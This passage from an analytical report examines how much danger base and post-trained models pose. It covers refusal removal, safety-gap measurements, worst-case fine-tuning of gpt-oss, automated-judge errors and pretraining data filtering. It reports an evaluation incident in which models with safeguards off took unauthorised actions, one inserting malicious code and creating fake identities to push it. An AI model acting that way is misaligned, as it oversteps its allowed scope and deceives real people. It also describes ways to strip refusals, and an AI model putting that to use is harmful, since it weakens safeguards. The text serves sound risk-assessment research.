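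The "pretrained" models measured here are also earlier checkpoints than most published base models. They come from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before mid-training, which for SmolLM3 covered another 3.2 trillion tokens. The difference between the pretrained and post-trained models therefore includes the effect of mid-training. The final base version of Olmo 3 would probably fall between the two.

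The paper gives several caveats. Every measured length is an upper bound, because someone may find a shorter program. The post-training data for both models included training examples for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test, which could partly explain why the tuned models needed so little help. The researchers ran two further tasks to isolate this effect. They also had no good way to estimate how long a program would need to be without a model, so they could not calculate *I*, the information in the model.

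The researchers suggest that *I* could help assess open-weight releases. If *I* is low for some dangerous task, publishing the weights doesn't make that task easier. The idea is attractive because it compares the world with and without the model. But a developer would need the quantity that the researchers couldn't estimate. An upper bound is also more useful for showing danger than for ruling it out. Finding a 500-byte program that makes a model good at a dangerous task would show that the ability is easy to bring out, but failing to find one would prove very little.

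Program length also doesn't measure the effort of finding the program, which may have taken a large dataset, many training runs and an expert who could recognise a good answer. All of these are freely available for school mathematics, but for a dangerous task, obtaining them may be the hardest part.

### Training on answers without questions

Following instructions is the ability that most clearly separates a tuned model from a base model, and even this seems to come largely from pretraining. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) deleted the instructions from ordinary instruction-tuning data and fine-tuned four base models on the replies alone, with a marker for the assistant's turn before each reply. A model trained this way might see an itinerary for Paris without the request for it, so it could not learn from this data how a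 reply should depend on a request.

Models trained on replies alone still followed instructions. Human raters accepted 90% of the replies from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 84% of those from the 2-billion-parameter one, averaged over three training datasets. The untuned base models rarely produced a valid reply. Normal instruction tuning worked better than training on replies alone. In a length-corrected comparison of the two methods on the larger Gemma model, an automated judge preferred the reply-trained version's answers 40% of the time. Reply-trained models also missed more details in complicated requests. Llama-3.1-8B met 69% of the individual requirements after training on replies alone and 77% after normal tuning.

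An and colleagues then added refusals to the training replies, again without the requests that had prompted them. The models learned to refuse unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on both requests and replies. The training data had no examples of which requests to refuse, although the refusals included explanations of the policy behind them. The models must have used what they had learned in pretraining to apply that policy to new requests. This fits the finding that base models already refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones.

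These base models may have gained some of their ability to follow instructions from instruction data or question-and-answer pages in their pretraining. Wherever the ability came from, someone who downloads one gets a model that can follow instructions after very little training, even if it rambles when first prompted.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the hardest case for the elicitation view, because it has produced the largest gains in reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether these gains include any problems that the base model couldn't already solve. They used a measure called pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

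$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. The measure can therefore rank two models differently depending on *k*. In the table, which uses invented numbers, reinforcement learning makes a model much better at one problem and unable to solve another.

| | Problem A, success rate | Problem B, success rate | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
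|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

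A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's working for 25 GSM8K problems that it had solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every test. The mathematics results come from true base models, but the coding and image experiments started with models that had already had some post-training.

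The same study found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, does extend what the model can solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model however many attempts each was given. So the limit Yue and colleagues describe applies to reinforcement learning as people then practised it, not to post-training in general. They suggest that longer training, better exploration or several rounds of interaction with an environment might overcome it.

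Later work has repeated the main result. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. But the paper also found that longer training modestly improved the model's reasoning, though formatting accounted for a larger improvement.

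*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) responds to Yue and colleagues with a stricter measure, which counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. It argues that the training does promote correct reasoning on this measure. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that earlier experiments stopped too soon, and report that prolonged training finds strategies that base models can't reach even with extensive sampling. NVIDIA, which developed ProRL, has since introduced a successor to deal with performance plateaus, so more training steps don't help indefinitely.

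The best explanation for the conflicting results comes from an experiment that controlled all of the models' training data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems of different difficulty and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

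On problems of the kind the model had seen in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Yue and colleagues had found the same on standard tests, which cover material common in pretraining data. When the training problems took 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally manage, pass@128 rose on harder problems too, by up to 42 points. Training on much harder problems helped less, because the model gets no reward if it never solves a problem. Reinforcement learning also transferred to a particular context when problems set in it made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1% or less.

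### Combining skills that a model already has

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to combine skills it has already learned separately. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned simple functions such as *f* and *g*, without any examples that combined them. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to work out *f(g(x))*, and the skill carried over to new settings.

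Other attempts have gone less well. On the mathematics tests in *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two skills separately almost always failed when a problem needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that a model with the individual skills learned nothing from reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems unless it had already seen some chains of two in supervised training.

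Qu's experiments with three small language models help to explain the disagreement. Models that could reliably carry out every step still did not improve with reinforcement learning if they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps fixed this, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains. So reinforcement learning can make success common if a model already sometimes produces a full solution. A model that can carry out the steps but never combines them needs some examples first, and a model that can't carry out the steps needs to be taught them.

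*Composition-RL* (2026) suggests that this works in larger models too. Models trained on pairs of linked problems did better on chains of three than models trained on single problems. Accuracy rose from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. But these are average scores, so the gains could reflect either a new ability or a more reliable old one.

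Some researchers expect agents, models that use tools over several steps, to gain more from reinforcement learning. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search a small collection of documents. They tested it on 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. Given 64 attempts at each question, the trained agent solved 5 questions that the original model never solved, and failed to solve 1 that the original had solved. They conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

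That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. On 100 mathematics problems that the training didn't cover, the trained model solved 3 that the original model had failed and failed 3 that it had solved, so differences of a few problems evidently arise by chance. A model that solves a question 1% of the time also has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so the original model may have been able to solve some of the 5 new questions. In their own analysis, Zhai and colleagues also found that training had mostly shifted probability among strategies that the model already used.

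The studies suggest that reinforcement learning on familiar kinds of problems mainly makes a model more reliable, but that training on problems slightly too hard for the model can extend its abilities. The balance between these effects may be different at the leading developers, which train much larger models for longer than these studies did.

### What added ability means for a base model's danger

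If post-training only brought out existing abilities, publishing a base model would release almost everything its tuned version can do, and the recipient would just have to supply the post-training. But if post-training adds abilities, anyone who removed the refusals from an open-weight tuned model would keep the added abilities, while someone starting from the base model would have to recreate them. In that case the base model is the less dangerous release, even though calling it "uncensored" suggests the opposite.

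How much less dangerous a base model is than its post-trained version depends on what the post-training covered. Developers focus mostly on mathematics, coding, reasoning and tool use, which are directly useful for breaking into computer systems. These would probably help less with a task that depends mainly on obscure facts or laboratory skill, because ordinary post-training doesn't supply those.

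Greater reliability can be as dangerous as a new ability, so the dispute over reinforcement learning matters less than it seems. Suppose a task takes ten consecutive steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the whole task 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the time. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, it completes the task about 60% of the time. The model is then far more useful to a wrongdoer, even though it has learned no new steps.

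A high pass@*k* score shows that a model has an ability, but not that a particular person could use it. Repeated attempts can make up for unreliability only if the user can recognise a success. Someone attacking a test copy of a computer system can run a hundred generated programs and see whether one works. Someone with a hundred different sets of instructions for making a dangerous substance can't easily tell which is right, and testing them would be slow, expensive and hazardous. A base model that is right 1% of the time may therefore be useful for the first task but almost useless for the second.

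A base model can also become more dangerous after its release, because anyone who has its weights can fine-tune it on new facts, as Raghavendra and colleagues did with news events, or on the reasoning of a stronger model that appears later. A developer who tests only the base model will miss this. A better test would measure what the model can do after the best post-training that a capable outsider could manage, without training it to refuse.

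## Willingness and ability to answer harmful requests

A model helps a wrongdoer only if it attempts the request and the attempt is good enough to be useful. Let *w(x)* be the probability that a model attempts request *x*, and let *u(x)* be the probability that an attempt is useful. The chance of a useful harmful answer is then

$$P(\text{useful answer}\mid x)=w(x)\times u(x)$$

Here *w* is the model's willingness, the factor that refusal training mainly lowers. The other factor, *u*, depends mostly on the model's capability but also on the user, because a trained biologist may be able to follow instructions that a beginner can't understand. Counting refusals measures *w* roughly but doesn't measure *u*, so it can't show which of two models is more dangerous.

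### An example with four models

The table applies the formula to four models, with invented numbers.

| Model | Chance of an attempt | Chance that an attempt is useful | Chance of a useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak base model | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Strong base model | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Strong tuned model | 3% | 60% | 1.8% |
| The same tuned model without refusals | 95% | 60% | 57% |

The weak base model attempts most harmful requests, but its answers are nearly always wrong. The strong base model refuses more often because its training data included more chatbot transcripts, but its answers are much better. The tuned model rarely attempts a harmful request, but its answers are better still because post-training has made it more reliable.

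The weak base model is the second most willing to answer harmful requests but the least likely to give a useful answer. A tuned model that attempts only one-twentieth as many requests is more likely to give one.

If nobody can alter the models, releasing the strong base model is more dangerous than releasing the strong tuned one (10% against 1.8%). Worries about "uncensored" base models rest on this comparison. But if the developer publishes the tuned model's weights, anyone who can remove its refusals gets the model in the last row, which at 57% is nearly six times as dangerous as the base model. Someone starting with the strong base model would have to supply the missing post-training to come close to that figure.

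### The safety gap in Llama and Qwen models

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) estimated both factors for real models in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They define a model's effective dangerous capabilities as its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in these capabilities between the released model and the same model without its safeguards. In the invented example, the gap for the tuned model is 57% minus 1.8%, or about 55 percentage points.

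To measure the gap, Dombrowski and colleagues tested willingness and ability on different questions and multiplied the results. A more direct test would have experts mark a model's answers to realistic dangerous questions, but the researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one with its answers would be risky.

The researchers measured willingness with 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and an automated judge decided whether the model complied. They measured ability with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related but harmless knowledge. Models rarely refuse these questions. The researchers also compared the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as its first token, so they could extract an answer even when its most likely reply was a refusal.

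The next table gives the biology results for five instruction-tuned Llama 3 models. The "without refusals" columns come from one removal method that the researchers applied at every size. The method changed accuracy by no more than a percentage point, so the table shows accuracy once. The last two columns show accuracy multiplied by compliance.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Compliance, as released | Compliance, without refusals | Product, as released | Product, without refusals |
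|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 |

As released, the largest model looks about as harmless as the smallest, but when refusals are removed from both, it scores twice as high. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. The gap is 0.32 for the smallest model and 0.65 for the largest, but it narrows slightly between 8 and 70 billion parameters because the unaltered 70-billion-parameter model already complied with 18% of the requests. The more consistent result is that the danger without refusals rises with each increase in model size.

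The contrast is sharpest in the 8-billion-parameter model, where a different removal method raised compliance from 0% to 98% and accuracy only from 73% to 74%. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* presents results like this as evidence that Meta's safety training suppresses compliance but leaves dangerous capability intact. These results show that the released model still has the knowledge, but not how much it had before Meta trained it to refuse, since any knowledge lost in that training would be missing from both the released model and the modified one.

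The product is also a crude measure. A model that knew nothing and complied with everything would score 0.25, because it would guess a quarter of the answers correctly. If *a* is the measured accuracy, a standard correction for guessing among four options is

$$a'=\frac{a-0.25}{1-0.25}$$

With this correction, the score without refusals falls from 0.33 to 0.25 for the smallest model and from 0.68 to 0.64 for the largest, so danger grows faster with model size than in the published figures.

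A less obvious problem comes from multiplying two averages. Over a set of requests,

$$\overline{w\,u}=\bar w\,\bar u+\text{Cov}(w,u)$$

where the bars mark averages and the covariance is positive if the model tends to attempt the requests it is good at. Take two requests and suppose that a model attempts one 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Suppose too that its attempts at one are useful 90% of the time and at the other 10%. Both averages are 50%, so their product is 25%. If the model is good at the request it usually attempts, the true chance of a useful answer is 41%. If it is good at the one it usually refuses, the true chance is 9%. Refusal training aims for the second pattern, so the product may overstate the danger of a model as released. Once a model attempts nearly everything, the covariance has little effect.

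Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models give a real case in which willingness is a poor guide to risk. As released, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, complied with 74% of the biology requests, and the largest, with 72 billion, complied with 21%. The smallest answered 51% of the WMDP biology questions correctly and the largest 84%. Multiplying compliance by accuracy still makes the small model look more dangerous, at 0.38 against 0.18. But with its refusals removed, the large model reached 0.82. The small model had few refusals to remove and little biology knowledge behind them, and attempts to make it more compliant made it less compliant.

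### gpt-oss with and without refusals

OpenAI made a more thorough comparison before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, and could train the model further but couldn't have built it from scratch.

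They first trained a version that refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts and kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They then trained versions to be as good as possible at biology or hacking, and compared them with OpenAI's o3, a more capable model then available only as a hosted service.

The biology results depended heavily on refusals. One test, Gryphon Free Response, asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure what it knew about the subject. The version trained for biology scored higher than the experts.

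The rise from 0 to above 20% reflects training in biology and in better use of a web browser as well as the removal of refusals, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the loss of refusals. Specialist training helped less where the model was weak. On tests of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the model still scored below the experts after training on data made for that purpose.

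The biology version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge (practical know-how that rarely gets written down) and lower on OpenAI's other internal biology tests. The two models were about equal on average across four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 at hacking.

The hacking tests are almost the reverse of Gryphon. The released gpt-oss never refused them, so its willingness was already at its maximum and training away refusals could not help. The model failed because it misjudged how long commands would take, struggled with its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. In OpenAI's simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it had hints. Only better general skills would have raised the product of willingness and ability.

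To estimate how many attempts a wrongdoer would need, Wallace and colleagues fitted a modified pass@*k* formula to the model's results on professional-level hacking challenges:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

If attempts were independent, α would be 1, as in the ordinary formula. It is lower when a model that fails once tends to fail again in the same way. They estimated that solving 75% of the challenges would take 367 attempts per challenge. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of software for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

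OpenAI concluded that neither the released model nor the altered versions reached its "High" threshold, which in biology means meaningfully helping a novice create a known threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that existing open models came close to the altered version on most of the biology tests. If anything, the comparison overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead, because the researchers hadn't given the other open models the same training. They also warn against judging releases only by the danger each one adds, since many small increases could still add up to a dangerous level.

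### Output that neither refuses nor helps

Both of these studies started from tuned models, which nearly always either refuse or try to answer. Base models often do neither, as Ministral's homework page showed. If *r* is the refusal rate and *n* the share of outputs that neither refuse nor attempt the request, then

$$w=1-r-n$$

As an invented example, suppose a base model refuses 30% of harmful requests, goes off topic on 45%, and attempts the other 25%. A tester who counts everything except a refusal as compliance will report 70% compliance, nearly three times the share of requests the model attempts.

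A base model's tendency to wander does not reliably prevent it from giving harmful answers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, found that base models could be prompted to give harmful answers as detailed as those of deliberately corrupted chat models. GPT-4 graded the answers on qualities such as relevance, factual accuracy and detail, but nobody checked whether they would work, so the result is stronger evidence about the form of a base model's answers than about their usefulness. It still means that a large *n* under one prompt does not guarantee a large *n* under another.

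Automated judges have particular trouble with incoherent output. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small instruction-tuned models on harmless tasks and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts before and after. One task was ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Some models overfit to ARC and began to answer every prompt with a single letter, including requests for help with crimes.

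The automated judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled many of these single-letter replies unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone commit a crime. After training on school science questions, the version of Qwen-3-4B that did best on ARC had 49% of its replies judged harmful, up from 27%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the judge was labelling replies unsafe when they really showed a lack of capability, probably because its training data contained no such replies.

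They recommend reporting a measure of coherence next to every safety score. Theirs is perplexity, which reflects how surprising a text is to another language model, in this case GPT-2. For a text of *T* tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

In tests of Qwen-3-4B, the share of replies judged harmful tended to rise with perplexity, which suggests that the judge was rating incoherent replies as harmful.

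Perplexity would help less with base models. GPT-2 would probably assign low perplexity to a page of invented forum posts because it is fluent English, even though it doesn't answer the request. A tester would also need to check that the reply addresses the request, and to give the model harmless questions of similar difficulty. If the model can't answer those in the same format, its safety score is weak evidence of how it would behave with a better prompt.

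Judges can disagree even when the output makes sense. On models trained to follow everyday instructions, a second judge, used to detect compliance, generally flagged more replies than Llama Guard did. Some replies evidently engaged with the request but contained nothing harmful. For the smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions as training went on. Results also depended on the choice of prompts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school mathematics seemed safer than the original on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another.

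All four models had already been post-trained when the study began, so these results are only indirect evidence about base models. They still matter for any comparison between a base model and its tuned version, because the base model is more likely to produce the kind of text that judges misread.

### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so evaluators who want to measure its abilities need a way around them. One option is to test a helpful-only model. Another is to have the developer of a hosted model turn off its classifiers for a trusted tester. Classifiers are separate filters, common on hosted models, that block dangerous requests or replies. Turning them off doesn't remove refusals that the model itself has learned, so the two approaches aren't quite equivalent.

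Users of open-weight models can remove the refusals themselves. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for this before releasing the models the researchers examined. Safeguards on hosted models sometimes fail, so a developer needs to know how much depends on them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests hosted models this way. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate weakness for models to find, and its defences are stronger. With their cyber safeguards off, both Astra models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

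Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of $429 and 42.6 hours. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. Sixteen months earlier, no model in OpenAI's tests could get through far simpler networks without hints.

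Refusal rates alone would have given the opposite ranking. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model that could break into the network, refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Multiplying these refusal rates by the success rates on Zero Energy would be a mistake, because the tasks differ. But an evaluator who had tested both models with all safeguards on could easily have missed the jump in ability.

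The Zero Energy results measure something close to *u*, under conditions that favoured the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A customer using the public version would also have to get past the safeguards. The results therefore don't give the chance that a customer could break into a real company, which is the product of both factors when measured against live defences.

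Testing models without safeguards carries its own risks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which the institute had turned off the developers' classifiers and given the models open internet access. It did this to measure their maximum capability. In 10 of 122 runs, models took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI now plans to limit internet access more tightly and monitor tests live.

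### Why a helpful-only test may still understate capability

Removing a model's refusals ensures that it attempts harmful requests, but it may still perform worse than it could with better training, tools or prompts. The score of such a "helpful-only" model is therefore a lower bound on its ability in that test, and a low score is weak evidence of safety.

Wallace and colleagues accept much of this objection to their study. Their training data was small and lacked important skills. It included many cryptography exercises but no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software. Their models used simple tools, although other researchers had improved results by splitting an attack among several cooperating models. Wallace and colleagues also note that many harmful capabilities depend more on broad knowledge than on reasoning, and that further pretraining might have supplied some of the hazardous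 biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data.

Removing a model's refusals can also make its answers worse, depending on the method. When Dombrowski and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless trivia, the quality of its answers was 93% as released, 92% after one removal method and 70% after another, cruder one. Its score on the multiple-choice biology questions hardly changed with either method, so a tester who looked only at that score wouldn't have noticed the damage. A tester who used the cruder method and looked only at written answers would have underestimated the model.

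Besides their main training, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried several other ways to improve gpt-oss at hacking, such as imitating a stronger model's successful attempts and choosing the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. This is decent evidence that they were near the limit of what those methods could do in 2025, but weaker evidence about methods invented since, which anyone who downloaded the weights can still apply.

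Tests can also overestimate what a model can do. Answering multiple-choice questions is easier than carrying out a laboratory procedure, and attacking a simulated network without defenders is easier than attacking a real one. These overestimates don't reliably cancel out the underestimates. For an open-weight release, underestimating is the worse mistake, because a developer can't recall a model once people have copies.

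The objection is stronger for base models, which need training or careful prompting to show what they can do. Dombrowski and colleagues note in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a summary of their work, that their software is designed for chat models and may need adapting for base models. Neither they nor Wallace and colleagues tested a base model. A fair comparison would give the base model helpful-only training, remove the tuned model's refusals without damaging its answers, and ask both the same questions.

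## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the base model

Anyone who has a tuned model's weights can train away its refusals and get at the dangerous knowledge still in the model. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping text on a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data. The base model then doesn't learn the subject, and a tuned version won't know it either unless post-training supplies it.

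Besides removing knowledge from the base model, developers have tried to teach it dispositions during pretraining, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. In the formula for a useful harmful answer, teaching such a disposition lowers *w*, the chance of an attempt, while removing knowledge lowers *u*, the chance that an attempt is useful.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological weapons. Their filter has two stages. Software first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on risky areas of biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data. A classifier, which is a small language model trained on labelled examples, then reads the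 rest and removes those it classifies as dangerous. The blocklist reduces the computing needed because the classifier doesn't have to read most documents, and the classifier can keep harmless documents that happen to mention pathogens. The whole filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

The researchers used the classifier on only part of the data. In the main stage of pretraining, they discarded every document the blocklist flagged (8.42%). In mid-training, they again discarded every flagged document for one model (9.36%), but for another they discarded only those the classifier also rejected (4.96%). They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they probably discarded a good deal of harmless science too.

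Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion in mid-training. A comparison model had the same design and number of training tokens, but its data was unfiltered. None of the models were instruction-tuned, so the results are direct evidence about base models.

To measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues started from the WMDP biology questions, the same multiple-choice set as in the safety-gap tests. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, and the researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it reached about 50%, so the ordinary score hardly separates knowledge from good guessing. They therefore made two harder versions. One keeps the 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer choices alone. The other is a cloze test of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the choices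 together. The researchers attach each possible answer *a* to the question *q* in turn, and take the model's choice to be the answer with the highest average log-probability per token:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\log p(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})$$

The filtered models did no better than chance on the cloze test, and did worse than the unfiltered model on the harder multiple-choice questions. They showed no apparent loss in reading, common sense or exam subjects other than biology.

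The filter had removed facts but not the ability to use them. In another test, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from biology abstracts and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models then answered well, as did the unfiltered model. Someone could exploit this by pasting in a paper or connecting the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the paper doesn't need the model. That is less convincing if the person can't understand the paper but the model can explain it.

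A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, did stop models from using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack, but no combination worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. Adding false information about dangerous biology to the mid-training data gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better.

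### Why halving the biology data made no visible difference in gpt-oss

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss seem to point to the opposite conclusion. The company used filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove harmful text, especially hazardous biology, from the pretraining data. It also roughly halved several ordinary biology-related datasets. To see what the halving did, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model that performs about as well on general tests and had the full biology data. When both were trained not to refuse, they did about equally well on biology.

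The most likely reason for the difference from Deep Ignorance is how much text each developer removed. Suppose a fact appears in 40 documents. Halving the data leaves about 20, which may be enough for the model to learn the fact, while a filter that catches 95% leaves two. If OpenAI halved the datasets by showing the model each document half as often, it may not have removed any fact completely.

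The comparison with o4-mini is also probably weak evidence about the GPT-4o filters. OpenAI developed o4-mini after GPT-4o, so it may well have used the same filters on both o4-mini and gpt-oss, in which case their biology training data differed only in ordinary text. O'Brien and colleagues compared nearly identical models, but gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many other ways, any of which could hide a small deficit. A model as large and as good at reasoning as gpt-oss can also sometimes work out an answer that a 6.9-billion-parameter base model would have to remember.

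Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might not quickly gain much by pretraining gpt-oss further on biology, since having twice as much biology text evidently didn't help o4-mini. This argument is reasonable for ordinary biology but much weaker for the hazardous material that the filters removed, because the comparison probably didn't test the effect of adding it.

### Hacking data and Kimi K3.1 Pro

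In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried removal on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 2.8 trillion parameters. Anyone can download the weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from both the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning tasks, but kept general coding. It said it didn't want to release open weights that would push hacking ability beyond that of any existing model.

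*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also moved it from above DeepSeek's model to below it, which fits the company's aim. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 points over K3. The released model still gained 47.7, about five-sixths of that, so most of the improvement in hacking evidently came from training that wasn't about hacking.

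That makes sense, because breaking into software relies heavily on reading code, using tools and retrying after failures, and Moonshot wanted to keep all of these abilities. The timing of the cuts may also have limited their effect. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, released in July. If so, anything K3 had learned about hacking in its original pretraining was already in the weights.

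### Working out what the filter removed

A model may reconstruct missing knowledge from harmless text. *Beyond Safe Data* demonstrates this in an invented medical world, where the researchers could control every fact that a small model saw. Some training sentences state what a drug does, such as "drug B leads to heart failure", which a doctor needs to know. Others start from the harm and name a drug that causes it, which a poisoner would ask for. The researchers removed only the second kind and then trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

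The model refused direct requests for a harmful drug, but it named one 30.6% of the time when the researchers supplied the start of the answer. After further training on harmless data, it did so 43.2% of the time. It had learned to reverse the facts left in its training data. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome from that data brought both figures close to zero, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

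Real subjects probably vary in how easily a model can do this. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise scientific facts that appear in few documents. Hacking seems closer to the drug example, since ordinary programming text contains much of what an attacker needs.

### Teaching dispositions during pretraining

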